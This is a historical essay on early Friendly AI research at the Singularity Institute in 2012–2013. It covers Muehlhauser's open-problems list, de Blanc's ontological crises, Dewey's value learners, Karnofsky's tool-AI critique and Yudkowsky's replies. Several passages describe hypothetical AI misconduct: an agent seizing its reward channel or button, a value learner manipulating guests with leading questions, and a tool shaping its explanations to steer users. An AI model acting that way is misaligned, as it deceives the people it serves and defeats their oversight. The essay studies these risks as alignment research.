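A few of the descriptions were careless. The January entry on timeless decision theory mentions a bug called the 5-and-10 problem, but a reader pointed out that Muehlhauser had described a different problem. In the actual 5-and-10 problem, an agent must choose between $5 and $10 and knows that it always takes the larger amount. It reasons that if it chose the $5, the $5 would have to be the better option, and so it takes the $5. The agent's mistake is to draw conclusions from "if I choose $5" when its knowledge of itself rules that choice out. Stated correctly, the problem is definite enough for a logician to work on. Muehlhauser replied that he planned to specify the problems more precisely before sending them to top academics for comment.

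Muehlhauser had already admitted that he had probably stated all of the problems poorly. He called the list a "first step" document and said the entries were "far away (so far) from mathematical precision" and would each break down into several subproblems, and often dozens. He was conceding much of what multifoliaterose had complained about a year earlier. But he also argued that defining each problem is part of the problem. He quoted the mathematician Richard Bellman, who wrote in 1961 that constructing a precise mathematical statement of a verbal problem is "itself a problem of major difficulty".

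Muehlhauser was optimistic because people had done this before. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov defined the complexity of a string of symbols as the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros are simple because a very short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly require a program about as long as the results. Claude Shannon had done something similar for information in 1948. In his theory, a toss of a fair coin yields one bit. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a toss yields only about 0.47 bits on average, because the result is easier to predict. Muehlhauser also mentioned Solomonoff on induction, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern on rational choice.

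These good examples of vague ideas becoming mathematics are all successes, and multifoliaterose had warned that people remember successes. Engineers in Shannon's time also already ran telegraph and telephone lines, so they could compare his limit on how fast a line can carry messages with what real equipment did. Friendly AI researchers had no self-improving AI to compare a theory with. Muehlhauser saw at least part of the difficulty, since he asked which problems people couldn't state precisely because they lacked an insight, and which because the problems were "irreparably confused".

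### Keeping a goal when the model of the world changes

The entry on ontological shifts was among the better developed. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. An AI from that time might have had the goal of keeping the amount of phlogiston in a room low. If it then discovered that fire uses up oxygen and that phlogiston doesn't exist, its utility function would refer to something no longer in its model of the world. It might conclude that it had succeeded forever, that it should keep fires out of the room, or that it no longer had a goal.

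Peter de Blanc had written a paper about such "ontological crises" in 2011, and *So You Want to Save the World* quotes his warning that the original utility function "may not be well-defined" in the new model. He suggested a way to carry the function over to the new model when both models have a finite number of states. Each model contains the probability of moving from one state to another after each action, and of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc's method looks for a translation from the new states to the old ones and another back, choosing the pair that makes the two models' predictions agree most closely. A translation may be uncertain, so that a new state becomes a 70% chance of one old state and a 30% chance of another.

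Write T(s | n) for the probability that the translation gives to the old state s when the new state is n. The new utility function is then an average of the old one:

U_new(n) = Σ_s T(s | n) × U_old(s)

For example, suppose a cleaning robot has a model in which the floor is either clean, worth 10, or dirty, worth 0. Its sensor always reads "clean" on a clean floor and "dirty" on a dirty one. The robot then adopts a better model with a third state, streaky, in which the sensor reads "clean" 70% of the time. If we ignore how the floor changes over time and compare only the sensor readings, clean must translate to clean, and dirty to dirty. Streaky must translate to 70% clean and 30% dirty, the only mix that predicts the right readings, so a streaky floor is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

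The result seems sensible, but it depends on the sensor, not on how much the robot's owner minds streaks. If the sensor read "clean" on 95% of streaky floors, a streaky floor would be worth 9.5. The new model might also include a state in which the floor is filthy and a sticker covers the sensor, so that it always reads "clean". The simplified method gives this state the full 10 points. De Blanc's full method also compares what happens after each action, but that helps only if the covered sensor makes some difference to what the models predict.

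This entry does well on the first two of the four tests. The problem has a precise statement for finite models, and someone who knew probability theory could immediately try the method on new examples or look for one that works with infinitely many states. The link to Friendly AI is also clear, since an AI that learns a lot will probably change its model of the world, and its makers will want its goals to survive the change. The entry's weak point is that a solution would be hard to recognise, because researchers can check whether a translation preserves the model's predictions but had no agreed way to check whether it preserves what the designers meant. As Muehlhauser wrote, de Blanc pointed towards some possible solutions, but these still needed development.

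### A goal about the world instead of a reward

Another problem on the list was how to give an AI a utility function over the external world. AIXI doesn't have one, since the reward it maximises is a number that arrives through an input channel. Its designers hope that it can get a high number only by doing what they want, but a sufficiently capable agent may find an easier way, such as taking control of the channel. Muehlhauser concluded that advanced agents of this kind would diverge from our wishes.

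He referred to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey, who proposed "value learners", agents that start out unsure which utility function they should maximise. A reward maximiser gives each possible action a the value

Σ_h P(h | past, a) × (total reward in h)

Here h is a complete history of everything the agent does and observes until it stops operating, and P(h | past, a) is the probability of that history given what has happened so far and the action a. The agent multiplies each history's probability by its total reward, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest sum. Dewey replaced the reward:

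Σ_h P(h | past, a) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h)

The agent now has a collection of candidate utility functions U. It scores each history h under every candidate and weights each score by P(U | h), the probability that U is correct given everything in that history. The formula contains no reward term. Observations can still affect the score, but they also serve as evidence about which utility function is correct.

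Suppose a robot has to serve a guest who is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. If the robot makes tea without asking, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it asks first, it loses 1 point for trying the guest's patience but always serves the right drink, which gives 10 − 1 = 9, so it asks even though nobody programmed it to ask questions.

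A reward maximiser might also ask, if the guest holds a button that gives the robot 10 points and presses it whenever he or she is pleased. But if the robot can grab the button, it can press it a hundred times and get 1,000 points without making a drink. A value learner has no such incentive, provided that P(U | h) is sensible, because its own presses reveal nothing about what the guest wants and don't produce any tea.

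Much depends on that proviso. Suppose coffee takes more work to make, so serving it loses the robot an extra 4 points. If the robot asks an honest question, it gets 9 points from guests who want tea and 5 from those who want coffee, an average of 7. Now suppose it asks, "You'd like tea, wouldn't you?", and every guest politely says yes. If P(U | h) counts every answer as true, the leading question scores 9, and the robot will manipulate its guests. If P(U | h) gives no weight to answers to leading questions, the robot still doesn't know which drink is right. Serving tea then scores only 5 − 1 = 4, so the honest question scores higher. Dewey's formula works with either rule, so somebody still has to specify how words, choices and facial expressions count as evidence about values.

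The formula also doesn't fully match the title of Muehlhauser's entry, because Dewey's utility functions score histories of actions and observations, which are the agent's own record and not the world itself. If a candidate function scores the robot's video of a cup of tea, a good fake video gets the same score as real tea. To value the tea itself, the agent has to infer from its history what is really on the table, and the function has to refer to something in the agent's model of the world. That brings back the problem of ontological shifts, because the model may change, so the two entries are more closely connected than their separate places on the list suggest.

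The value learner has an exact definition once someone supplies the probabilities and the candidate utility functions. A programmer could begin with a toy world like the one above and check whether the agent manipulates people. The entry therefore has a precise statement and a first step. It also has a partial test of success, because the programmer knows the right utility function in a toy world, though nobody knows it for real people. Muehlhauser called the paper "only the first step in this direction", which seems right.

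### Extrapolating human values

To use a value learner for Friendly AI, designers would need to know what makes a utility function the right one for humanity. The entries on safe goals address this question, but Muehlhauser had much less to offer on it.

One entry is about deriving a utility function from what people want. The commenter on Yudkowsky's talk had thought that getting some utility function from observing people was rather trivial and that the hard part was compressing the result. This was too optimistic because, as Muehlhauser pointed out in the list, people break the axioms of utility theory. He cited the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who in a 1979 paper asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of 95 people, 80% took the certain 3,000. In another question, with both chances cut to a quarter, 65% preferred a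 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000.

No utility function fits both majority choices. Let u be the utility of an amount of money, with u(0) = 0. The first choice means that u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). The second means that 0.25 × u(3,000) < 0.2 × u(4,000). Multiplying both sides by 4 gives u(3,000) < 0.8 × u(4,000), which contradicts the first inequality. Some function can always describe everything a person did, for example by giving a point for each choice they made, but an AI can't use such a function to work out what to do for that person next.

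Economists and computer scientists had methods for extracting preferences from behaviour, but they used them for narrow purposes, such as software that helps someone make one kind of decision. Muehlhauser wanted more powerful and universal methods. In his interview with MIRI he had also put some hope in neuroscience. He said that researchers had found neurons that seem to encode how much value the brain expects from the actions it is considering. He also said that the brain encodes expected utility as quantities and not just as a ranking, and that this avoids Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result in economics about the limits of combining rankings. But Amartya Sen had shown in 1970 that quantities avoid the theorem only if one person's units are also comparable with another's. A brain scan doesn't establish that, so these quantities help less with combining different people's values than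 they might seem to.

Even a complete description of someone's present desires would not be enough. Muehlhauser told MIRI that he wanted to eat salty foods all day but wished he didn't, and certainly didn't want an AI to feed them to him all day. So he wanted an AI to extrapolate people's values, as in CEV. Philosophers had long studied such extrapolation under names such as ideal preference theory. Muehlhauser wrote in *So You Want to Save the World* that they had mainly shown that certain approaches fail, and that "we still have no value extrapolation algorithms that might plausibly work".

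He cited a 1994 paper by the philosopher David Sobel, which shows how the failure comes about. On one popular theory, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you fully knew what each of your possible lives was like. Sobel argued that nobody could have all this knowledge at once. He gave the example of an Amish person who doesn't know what other ways of life society offers. You can't know from the inside what that ignorance is like while also remembering a hundred other lives. You could perhaps live them one after another, forgetting each before starting the next, but somebody would have to restore all the memories at the end, and it isn't clear that the resulting person would be a trustworthy judge. Designing an extrapolation procedure means choosing between such options, and the choice may change the answer.

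The people who preferred the certain 3,000 pounds raise the same difficulty on a small scale. If someone shows them the contradiction, some may change their first answer and others their second. Which answer a person changes might depend on who explains the contradiction and in what order. A theory of extrapolation would need a rule for which explanation counts, and the person's present desires may not determine that rule.

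Muehlhauser mentioned another route, letting real humans reason about their preferences until these become stable. They might do it faster as uploads (emulated brains), though he worried that research on uploads could lead to a dangerous brain-like AI first. It was also unclear whose values to extrapolate. An AI would need to know what counts as a human, and whether to scan everyone or only some people. The choice would matter less if the values of very different people converged after enough reflection, but the philosophers he cited gave little reason to be confident they would.

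Of the entries here, value extrapolation has the strongest link to Friendly AI, because the designers of a Friendly AI want to avoid giving it the wrong goals. It does badly on the other three of the four tests. It had no precise statement, and nobody could say how to recognise a correct extrapolation. A philosopher could still do useful work by refuting another proposal, as Sobel did, but this was a less definite starting point than de Blanc's paper, whose readers could begin calculating immediately.

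### How ready the other entries were

The entry on approximating perfect Bayesianism, the ideal use of evidence to update probabilities, is at the opposite extreme. Thirty yes-or-no variables already have 2^30, or about a billion, possible combinations. Computer scientists had proved in 1990 that exact calculation in a general network of such variables is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method probably doesn't exist, and in 1993 that even approximating the answer is NP-hard. *So You Want to Save the World* lists several practical methods that people used anyway, such as random sampling. A student could join this research at almost any large university, and could tell whether a new method was faster or more accurate. But such methods help every AI, whatever its goals, and Muehlhauser was aware of the risk this creates, since he himself asked which problems are safe to discuss.

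Some of the entries on goals are narrower than value extrapolation, and it is easier to see where to begin on them. One is how to act when you aren't sure which moral theory is true. Say you are 90% confident in a theory on which eating meat is harmless and gives you 1 unit of enjoyment, and 10% confident in a theory on which it is a serious wrong, worth −100. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1, so you shouldn't eat it. But neither theory includes a way to compare its units with the other's. If the wrong counts as −1 on the first theory's scale, the expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and eating meat becomes the better choice. A philosopher could start by looking for a principled way to compare the units. Another problem is how to compare outcomes in an infinite universe. If the universe already contains infinitely much happiness, adding one more happy person doesn't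 change the total, so an AI that simply added up happiness would have no reason to help anybody.

Most of the architecture entries assume that an advanced AI would be an agent with explicit probabilities and a utility function that its makers can inspect. Muehlhauser had told MIRI that a safe AI would probably have to use decision theory and not a "relatively opaque neural nets mechanism", since people would need to test its decisions mathematically. In January he treated this as an open question, asking whether people might be able to predict that an AI would be friendly even if its utility function was not transparent, or it had none. This was a good question to put first in the group, because if the answer was yes, or if people built opaque systems regardless, many of the later problems would need restating, however well someone had solved them for the ideal agent.

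The 12 strategy entries include how to reduce the risk of an arms race between governments, how to attract more funding, and how donors can get the most risk reduction for their money. Some are sensible research questions for an economist or a political scientist. For example, Robin Hanson had already published economic models of emulated brains, and Muehlhauser suggested developing such models to predict how quickly AI would take off and whether a single power would end up in control. But nobody could solve the strategy questions the way one solves a math problem, and they would not have satisfied quartz, who had asked for a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

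So a researcher who arrived in January 2012 had a starting point, which the institute had not offered in 2010, but some entries were much more useful than others. The most usable were questions that someone like de Blanc or Dewey had already turned into a formula. Muehlhauser's contribution to those entries was to collect them and explain why they mattered. Later in 2012, in his *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”*, he wrote that the January list mapped out some broad categories of research questions but didn't explain what the technical research agenda was.

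## GiveWell's criticism and the proposal for a technical document, 2012

When GiveWell first commented on the institute in 2010, Karnofsky wrote that he would eventually explain his doubts more thoroughly. He did so in May 2012 in a long LessWrong post, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". GiveWell had by then extended its search beyond fields such as international aid, so it could have recommended the institute, and Karnofsky explained why it would not. He raised three objections to the research and made separate complaints about the organisation. Muehlhauser read a draft and commented that the complaints were either correct or mistakes that the institute had not yet answered in clear writing.

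### Whether a finished theory would make an AI safe

Karnofsky began by imagining that the institute had built an AI far more intelligent than any human and had a formal argument that the AI's utility function was Friendly. In this scenario, a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people have checked the argument, and the institute then switches the AI on. Karnofsky estimated a chance of over 90% that the outcome would be as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI.

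He quoted Wei Dai's comparison with cryptography and thought it understated the danger of relying on a proof. The programmers might fail to capture the values they had in mind, or capture them exactly and discover that those values lead to catastrophe. Even if the utility function was fine, the AI's model of the world might contain an error that shows up only after the AI has changed a great deal. His intuition was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

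Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure, but a simple calculation shows how one could arrive at it. If a design has 11 parts that all have to be right, and each has an 80% chance of being right after all the checking, the whole design has about a 9% chance of working (0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.086). If each part has a 98% chance, the design has about an 80% chance. The result depends heavily on how reliable the checkers are, and nobody had any data on that.

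Multifoliaterose had complained that nobody could start work on Friendly AI. Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the institute had finished the work, and still doubted that the result would be safe. A list of well-defined problems might have satisfied multifoliaterose, but Karnofsky could still expect a disaster even if every problem on it were solved. His doubt concerns the last two of the four tests, whether people can recognise a solution and whether it would help.

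He also doubted that anyone would need the theory. He still thought specialised AI might overtake it, and added that friendliness might come with ordinary development. As far as he knew, programmers could judge the intelligence of Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, only by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. "Intelligent" would then already mean something close to "does what we want". He put the probability at over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant. The Watson example works only while people can judge the answers, and an AI that plans to seize its reward channel may give good answers until it does.

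Yudkowsky responded in June with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), to which Muehlhauser and Shulman contributed. He wrote that he had never expected a proof to guarantee safety. An AI might work if its designers prove that its goals survive self-modification, but it certainly won't if they prove nothing. He argued that safety depends mostly on proving the right thing, since most goals that look plausible would be fatal even if they stayed stable. But he asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that a hundred careful experts would miss something. He considered human values complicated, though not infinitely so, and said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and "no penalty for guessing wrong". Yudkowsky conceded a good deal with that condition, because Karnofsky's complaint was that a wrong guess would be final.

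### Tool AI and the exchange about AIXI

Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI, his name for the kind of program, like Google Maps, that he had described in his emails with Tallinn (GiveWell 2011). He now said that a tool and an agent differ in only one step. Both calculate which action would score highest, but an agent then carries out that action, while a tool only displays it. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can always make the program display the action instead of carrying it out.

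Karnofsky thought people could build a powerful tool first, then use it to think through the design of a safe agent and test a utility function before any agent acted on it. That might make all previous Friendliness theory redundant. He thought the institute was encouraging people to build agents, so its work would increase the risk if it had any effect. It bothered him that the institute had published practically nothing about the idea of a tool.

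Yudkowsky answered that tool AI was not such an obvious idea that failing to discuss it was negligent. Prominent AI researchers had proposed many other solutions, and most software acts without asking anyone, as when a car adjusts its fuel mix without waiting for approval. He also thought "just make suggestions" sounded safe only because it was in English. Karnofsky's emails contained a short sketch of the program in code, and Yudkowsky identified four parts that nobody knew how to write: understanding what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without examining every possible one, and explaining the plan to the user.

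Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube to show why finding the plan is hard. Anyone can check what a given sequence of moves does, but researchers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in at most 20 moves. Explaining the plan may be no easier. If you ask the chess computer Deep Blue why you should move a pawn, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible moves. A designer might therefore have the tool choose its explanations by their effect on the user. He borrowed an example of how this could go wrong from the LessWrong user Viliam_Bur. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and near. The person then commits suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

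This example doesn't quite fit Karnofsky's design, in which the program scores actions and reports the best one by a fixed procedure, without choosing words for their effect. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could make a superhuman plan intelligible. The disagreement depends on whether people can understand a plan they could never have made without the help of a program that predicts how they will react to the explanation.

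Karnofsky then tried to make the discussion more exact. In a comment he wrote that he had seen little "formal precision about the challenge of Friendliness", and that it was mainly the institute's job to supply it. He suggested using AIXI as a test case, on the assumption that someone had found an efficient approximation of it:

1. Write a program that calculates AIXI's best policy, prints it in readable form and answers questions about its effects, but has no means of carrying it out.
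2. Examine the policy, and adjust the program until the policy looks safe and desirable.
3. Carry out the policy by other means.
4. Repeat this until the program reliably produces good policies, and only then consider automating more of it.

Yudkowsky replied that the trouble starts with the first item, because the programmers don't know what the parts of AIXI's hypotheses represent and so can't direct it at something in the outside world. He had listed this as an open problem in his Summit talk, and now described a small version. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, and a glider is a pattern that moves across the grid. The task is to specify an agent that would try to make gliders if it had unlimited computing power, without telling it in advance that the world consists of cells. One of its hypotheses may represent the world as a grid and another as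 a list of moving shapes, so the specification has to identify the gliders in both.

This problem was more precise than the entry about goals over the external world in Muehlhauser's January list. It had a defined environment and goal, and a mathematician could start on it without first settling what humans value. It met Karnofsky's request for precision well, but it did not address his doubt about whether solving such problems would lead to a safe AI.

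Yudkowsky also worried that the tool's answers might omit important consequences. Suppose a user asks how to get his grandmother out of a burning house, and one of the tool's two plans would destroy her music collection. Without information that she values the music, the tool may not mention the loss. It could not list every consequence instead, because the list would never end.

Karnofsky accepted that these problems sounded very difficult, but pointed out that ordinary software had repeatedly overcome them. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and doesn't think like its users, yet makes good predictions about the outside world and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky thought this was arguing by analogy, and that everybody in such debates had a favourite one. His counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films.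 It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be hard to work out why it made a particular recommendation. He planned to keep parts of a Friendly AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might be 30% of the total difficulty.

Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix programmers had good ways to see why their program recommended a film. He asked for detailed examples of existing software for which the tool approach had failed and developers needed something closer to a proof of safety in advance. One commenter named cryptographic libraries and the Space Shuttle's navigation software. Another pointed out that attackers can break even a proven encryption scheme, for instance by measuring how long it takes to run, which the proof ignores. Cryptography therefore supports both the case for working out the theory first and Karnofsky's doubt that theory is enough.

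In July Muehlhauser argued in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that the first objection depends on the second. If tools are not much safer than agents, all that remains of the first objection is that Friendliness theory can reduce the risk but not remove it, which the institute had said all along. He added that even if six teams carefully built tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Karnofsky had already answered this in his essay, arguing that a team that ignores ordinary caution to get ahead would hardly slow down to use Friendliness theory.

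### Output and management

Karnofsky also complained that the institute published little for its size and that its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on theory. He repeated his wish for achievements that outsiders could recognise. He found no clear measure of progress in its published plans beyond basic aims, such as designing a new website, and vague ones, such as publishing more papers.

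His other points were about management and judgement. Thieves had taken $118,803 from the institute in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. He saw few impressive endorsements and thought the staff believed, without good evidence, that they were unusually rational. A donor could fairly consider these points, but they have little bearing on whether the theory would work.

Karnofsky also rejected the argument that such an important goal justifies a donation even if the chance of success is tiny, as did Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought this was his main disagreement with the institute's supporters.

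Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He attributed the lack of research to the need to build a movement first. He said a Friendly AI team would require at least a few million dollars a year and some exceptional mathematicians, and that until very recently there had not been enough interest or money. He also argued that commercial products would distract from the main work and that forecasts about the next 30 years don't provide quick feedback.

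He also argued that the institute had a broader purpose than Karnofsky thought. It wanted experts who could tell which research was likely to matter, whatever kind of AI people built. Karnofsky answered that a broader purpose makes an organisation harder to judge, so donors should demand more evidence that its people are exceptional. If the institute had a narrow task, such as working out how to design a provably safe utility function, a donor could set expectations and check the results. A list of precise problems would have helped donors do this, because other researchers can check a proof long before anyone builds an AGI, even if the proof's value for safety remains uncertain.

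In the discussion of Muehlhauser's reply, a commenter asked how anyone could know the institute was able to choose the right mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that people who were not convinced by his writings should probably instead fund the Center for Applied Rationality, a related group that trained people in reasoning. The commenter objected that even a very good art critic is not necessarily a good artist.

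### Hallquist on the term "Friendly AI"

Part of the dispute was about what "Friendly AI" meant. On 20 May Chris Hallquist (2012), in *Work harder on tabooing “Friendly AI”*, asked people to say what they meant without using the term, a common exercise on LessWrong known as "tabooing" a word. One definition limited the term to AIs with a stable and desirable utility function. But a paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon seemed to treat "Oracle AI", which only answers questions, and "Nanny AI", which watches over humanity until people are ready for something more powerful, as alternatives to Friendly AI. Hallquist didn't see why an oracle or a nanny couldn't have such a utility function.

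In the comments, Kaj Sotala collected quotations showing that Yudkowsky used the term for any safe and beneficial AI, while other writers used it for Yudkowsky's particular approach. John Maxwell suggested splitting the idea into separate questions:

- Will creating a given AI have good consequences?
- To what extent does the AI have a utility function?
- How can we define humanity's utility function?
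- How closely does the AI's utility function match that definition?
- Is the AI's utility function stable?

These two questions are much easier to discuss separately, because a tool AI might do well on the first even if the answer to the second is "not at all". Karnofsky mostly used "Friendly AI" in the narrow sense, an agent that maximises the right utility function, so he saw a tool as an alternative to it. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended the broad sense, in which someone who works on safe tools is also working on Friendly AI. The difference in definitions explains some of their disagreement over whether tool AI would make the institute's work useless, but not their disagreement over whether tools are safe.

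Muehlhauser's reply to Hallquist shows that the third question was still far from being a research problem. He wrote that Friendly AI might be an incoherent idea if a beneficial superintelligence required something like CEV and nobody could ever make sense of combining and extrapolating human values. He suspected that there was a better, related question, but wrote that "right now we are fundamentally philosophically confused" about what these words could usefully mean.

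Another commenter thought the vagueness was unavoidable, because anyone who knew in enough detail what "Friendly AI" meant would already have its source code. The commenter compared this to quicksort, a method of sorting a list, because you can't know exactly what quicksort is without knowing how to do it. But you can define a sorted list without knowing how to produce one, and the commenter later made the same distinction between an algorithm and what one wants it to do. The critics lacked a definition of what people want from a Friendly AI, and they could reasonably ask for one before anybody had a design.

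### The proposal of June 2012

In June Muehlhauser posted *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* as part of a series on ways to reduce AI risk with money. He had suggested such a document soon after he arrived as an intern in April 2011. People who became convinced that Friendly AI mattered often asked what the technical research agenda was. They couldn't find it in *So You Want to Save the World*, and he wrote that the institute had not yet explained much of it anywhere. He named five problems and mentioned that there were several others:

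1. Find a version of Solomonoff induction based on second-order logic.
2. Find a "non-Cartesian" version of Solomonoff induction.
3. Derive utility functions from psychologically realistic models of how humans make decisions.
4. Formalise value extrapolation.
5. Build microeconomic models of self-improving systems, for instance to estimate how fast an AI would take off.

The first is a more specific form of a problem from Yudkowsky's talk. Second-order logic can make statements about all properties of things as well as about all things, so it can describe the box from the hypercomputation problem, which ordinary Solomonoff induction leaves out. Wei Dai replied that he wasn't sure this was "the right problem" and linked to a post he had just written. One reason for doubt is that, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no formula in such a language can pick out exactly the language's true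 sentences. A box that recognised those sentences would again lie outside the hypotheses, so a stronger logic would still leave some boxes out.

The second problem arises because AIXI treats its environment as separate from itself. It can predict that its camera will go dark if an anvil falls on it, but in every hypothesis it considers, it goes on choosing actions afterwards. As Yudkowsky put it, such an AI "may drop an anvil on its own head". A non-Cartesian version would include hypotheses in which the machine doing the predicting is a physical object that can break. A commenter, apparently Wei Dai again, thought one of the five problems was no longer a major open problem because updateless decision theory, which Dai had devised, already solved it well enough. He most likely meant this one.

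For the fourth, Muehlhauser referred to an attempt by Paul Christiano, then a graduate student in theoretical computer science, to define an AI's goal as whatever a precisely modelled person would decide on after thinking for a very long time. This gave people a definition to criticise, but Sobel's questions about how the person should reflect, and in what order, also apply to it.

For the fifth, suppose an AI takes 12 months to double its abilities for the first time. If every later doubling takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds 24 months (12 + 6 + 3 + …). If each takes one and a half times as long as the one before, the tenth alone takes about 38 years. An economist could try to estimate from the history of research which case is more realistic. The answer would help people judge how much time they would have to correct mistakes, but not how to design the AI.

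Muehlhauser wanted the document to state the problems "as formally and precisely as possible", while allowing that some were easier to formalise than others. His model was Hutter's 2009 paper "Open Problems in Universal Induction and Intelligence". Hutter could ask precise questions about what AIXI lacks because he had defined it first. His paper was therefore a good model for the first two problems, which are about extending a theory that already has an exact definition. Friendly AI had no comparable theory, so for the problems about human values, the document would have had to supply the definitions as well as the questions.

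Under the plan, Yudkowsky, who knew the problems best, would spend a month describing them in a series of LessWrong posts. Muehlhauser would then organise a team of about ten researchers to rewrite the posts in academic form over several months, with Yudkowsky's help where necessary. The institute would publish the result, possibly in a journal. Muehlhauser estimated that the project would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own, and $40,000 for staff, remote researchers and perhaps academic consultants. The $40,000 was about 8% of the institute's yearly spending in early 2011.

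Money was therefore not the main obstacle. The plan relied on Yudkowsky alone to write down the problems, and he had many other projects. In July Muehlhauser told a worried donor that Yudkowsky planned to start in mid-August. In October 2013, according to Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky still needed to describe "a bunch of open problems" as quickly as possible.

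When commenters asked who the document was for, Muehlhauser said it was for every smart person who already cared about AI risk and wanted to know the agenda. He thought it didn't matter much where the institute published it, since the institute would mostly email it to people who were already interested. This would have helped with recruitment but done less to satisfy critics like quartz and Karnofsky, who wanted judgements from people with no prior commitment to the cause.

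### The case for a partly secret agenda

Muehlhauser wrote that much of the agenda should stay secret, for the same reasons one might keep the DNA of a synthetic supervirus secret. He thought other parts were safe to explain, so that a broad community of researchers could contribute.

How much to withhold depends on how much of the research would also help people who don't care about safety. In the remark that quartz had quoted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that most of what one needs to know for Friendly AI is how AGI works. If that is right, most solutions to the architecture problems would also help someone build an unsafe AI. For example, a method that lets an AI care about real people instead of its inputs would also let it care about the number of real paperclips. One commenter on the proposal argued that existing approaches were safe because they lacked a utility function over the real world,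 and that such a function would be "a step towards robot apocalypse". The commenter also doubted that the institute would ever define one.

The problems about human values carry less of this risk, since a method for extracting those values is mostly useful to someone who wants an AI to respect them. But Muehlhauser named both kinds in public without explaining where he drew the line. He later said the policy was to decide case by case.

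Another commenter was "uncomfortable" with the secrecy. Outsiders can't tell a secret agenda from no agenda, so a secret one can't be used to rebut the charge that there is none. The institute's supporters had some reason to be careful, since the lists that Newsome's group had held back in 2010 were, by his own account, unfinished.

As a compromise, the institute could have shown the sensitive parts to a few outsiders in confidence. GiveWell's policy was not to publish or discuss a charity's private information without its consent, so Karnofsky could have read such material. But he promised to read official replies only if the institute had cleared them for public release. Secrecy also makes his first objection harder to answer. He expected the theory to fail even if a hundred of the world's best people checked it, and an institute that kept its most important work private would have fewer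 people to check it.

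## Yudkowsky's open-problems series and its first report, 2012–2013

Yudkowsky began writing in October 2012, about six weeks later than planned. He started with a sequence of LessWrong posts on truth, causality and logic, which he told readers would prepare them for another sequence, "Open Problems in Friendly AI". *Proposal for “Open Problems in Friendly AI”* had allowed him one month for the whole series, but the 16 preparatory posts alone took three months. Yudkowsky (2018) later collected them on one page, *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*.

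### Sixteen posts of preparation

He warned experienced readers that the first post might seem elementary. Much of it might be standard philosophy, he wrote, but most people didn't know it, and the later posts would build on it. Another reason to begin with philosophy was that the institute's staff considered most of the problems in the series still philosophical, and thought someone would have to turn them into mathematics before solving them.

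The first post describes a psychology experiment. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room. Anne then moves the marble to a box. Children under four typically say that Sally will look in the box, because they keep track only of where the marble is. Older children also keep track of where Sally thinks it is, so they can see that her belief is false.

Yudkowsky then asked whether an AI working alone would need a general idea of truth. Suppose it is 98% sure that it is daytime and the sky is blue, and somebody ships it to another continent, where it sees a black sky. It can correct its belief without that idea. It needs the idea only to think about which ways of forming beliefs work well, which an AI that rewrites its own code would have to do.

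Yudkowsky also asked which statements can be true or false. He wanted a rule that excludes meaningless statements without excluding anything that might be true. Some philosophers had held that a statement means something only if it makes a difference to what we could observe. That rule would exclude the statement that a photon still exists after travelling so far through the expanding universe that it can never return. No experiment could test this, but the answer would matter to anyone planning to send a colony ship equally far. The designers of an AI face a similar choice when they decide which hypotheses it can consider, as the hypercomputation problem had shown for Solomonoff induction.

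Five posts on causality and five on logic came next in the collection. In first-order logic, which can't make statements about all properties as second-order logic can, the usual axioms of arithmetic don't fully determine what the numbers are. The axioms also hold for collections that contain extra numbers larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on. *Second-Order Logic*, the last of the logic posts, explains that first-order logic can't even express that something is finite, though it can prove that there are infinitely many primes. Second-order logic can express finiteness, and Muehlhauser had asked in his list for a version of Solomonoff induction based on it. The final two posts in the collection are about statements that mix physical fact with logic, including moral statements.

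The 16 posts gave researchers no problem to work on. They contain puzzles, which Yudkowsky called "meditations", but he followed them with his own answers. A reader of the whole series would have understood what second-order logic could do, but not yet what the institute wanted researchers to do with it.

### What an AI gains by improving itself

The first open problem to appear in full was the last one on Muehlhauser's list, about how fast a self-improving AI would grow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses it over 93 pages. MIRI (2013) announced the report on 29 April as an explanation of "one of the open problems of our research program". Yudkowsky told LessWrong readers that he had meant to write a sequence of posts but, after further work, had 40,000 words too compressed to divide up easily. He hoped the report was a more coherent successor to his 2008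 debate with Hanson.

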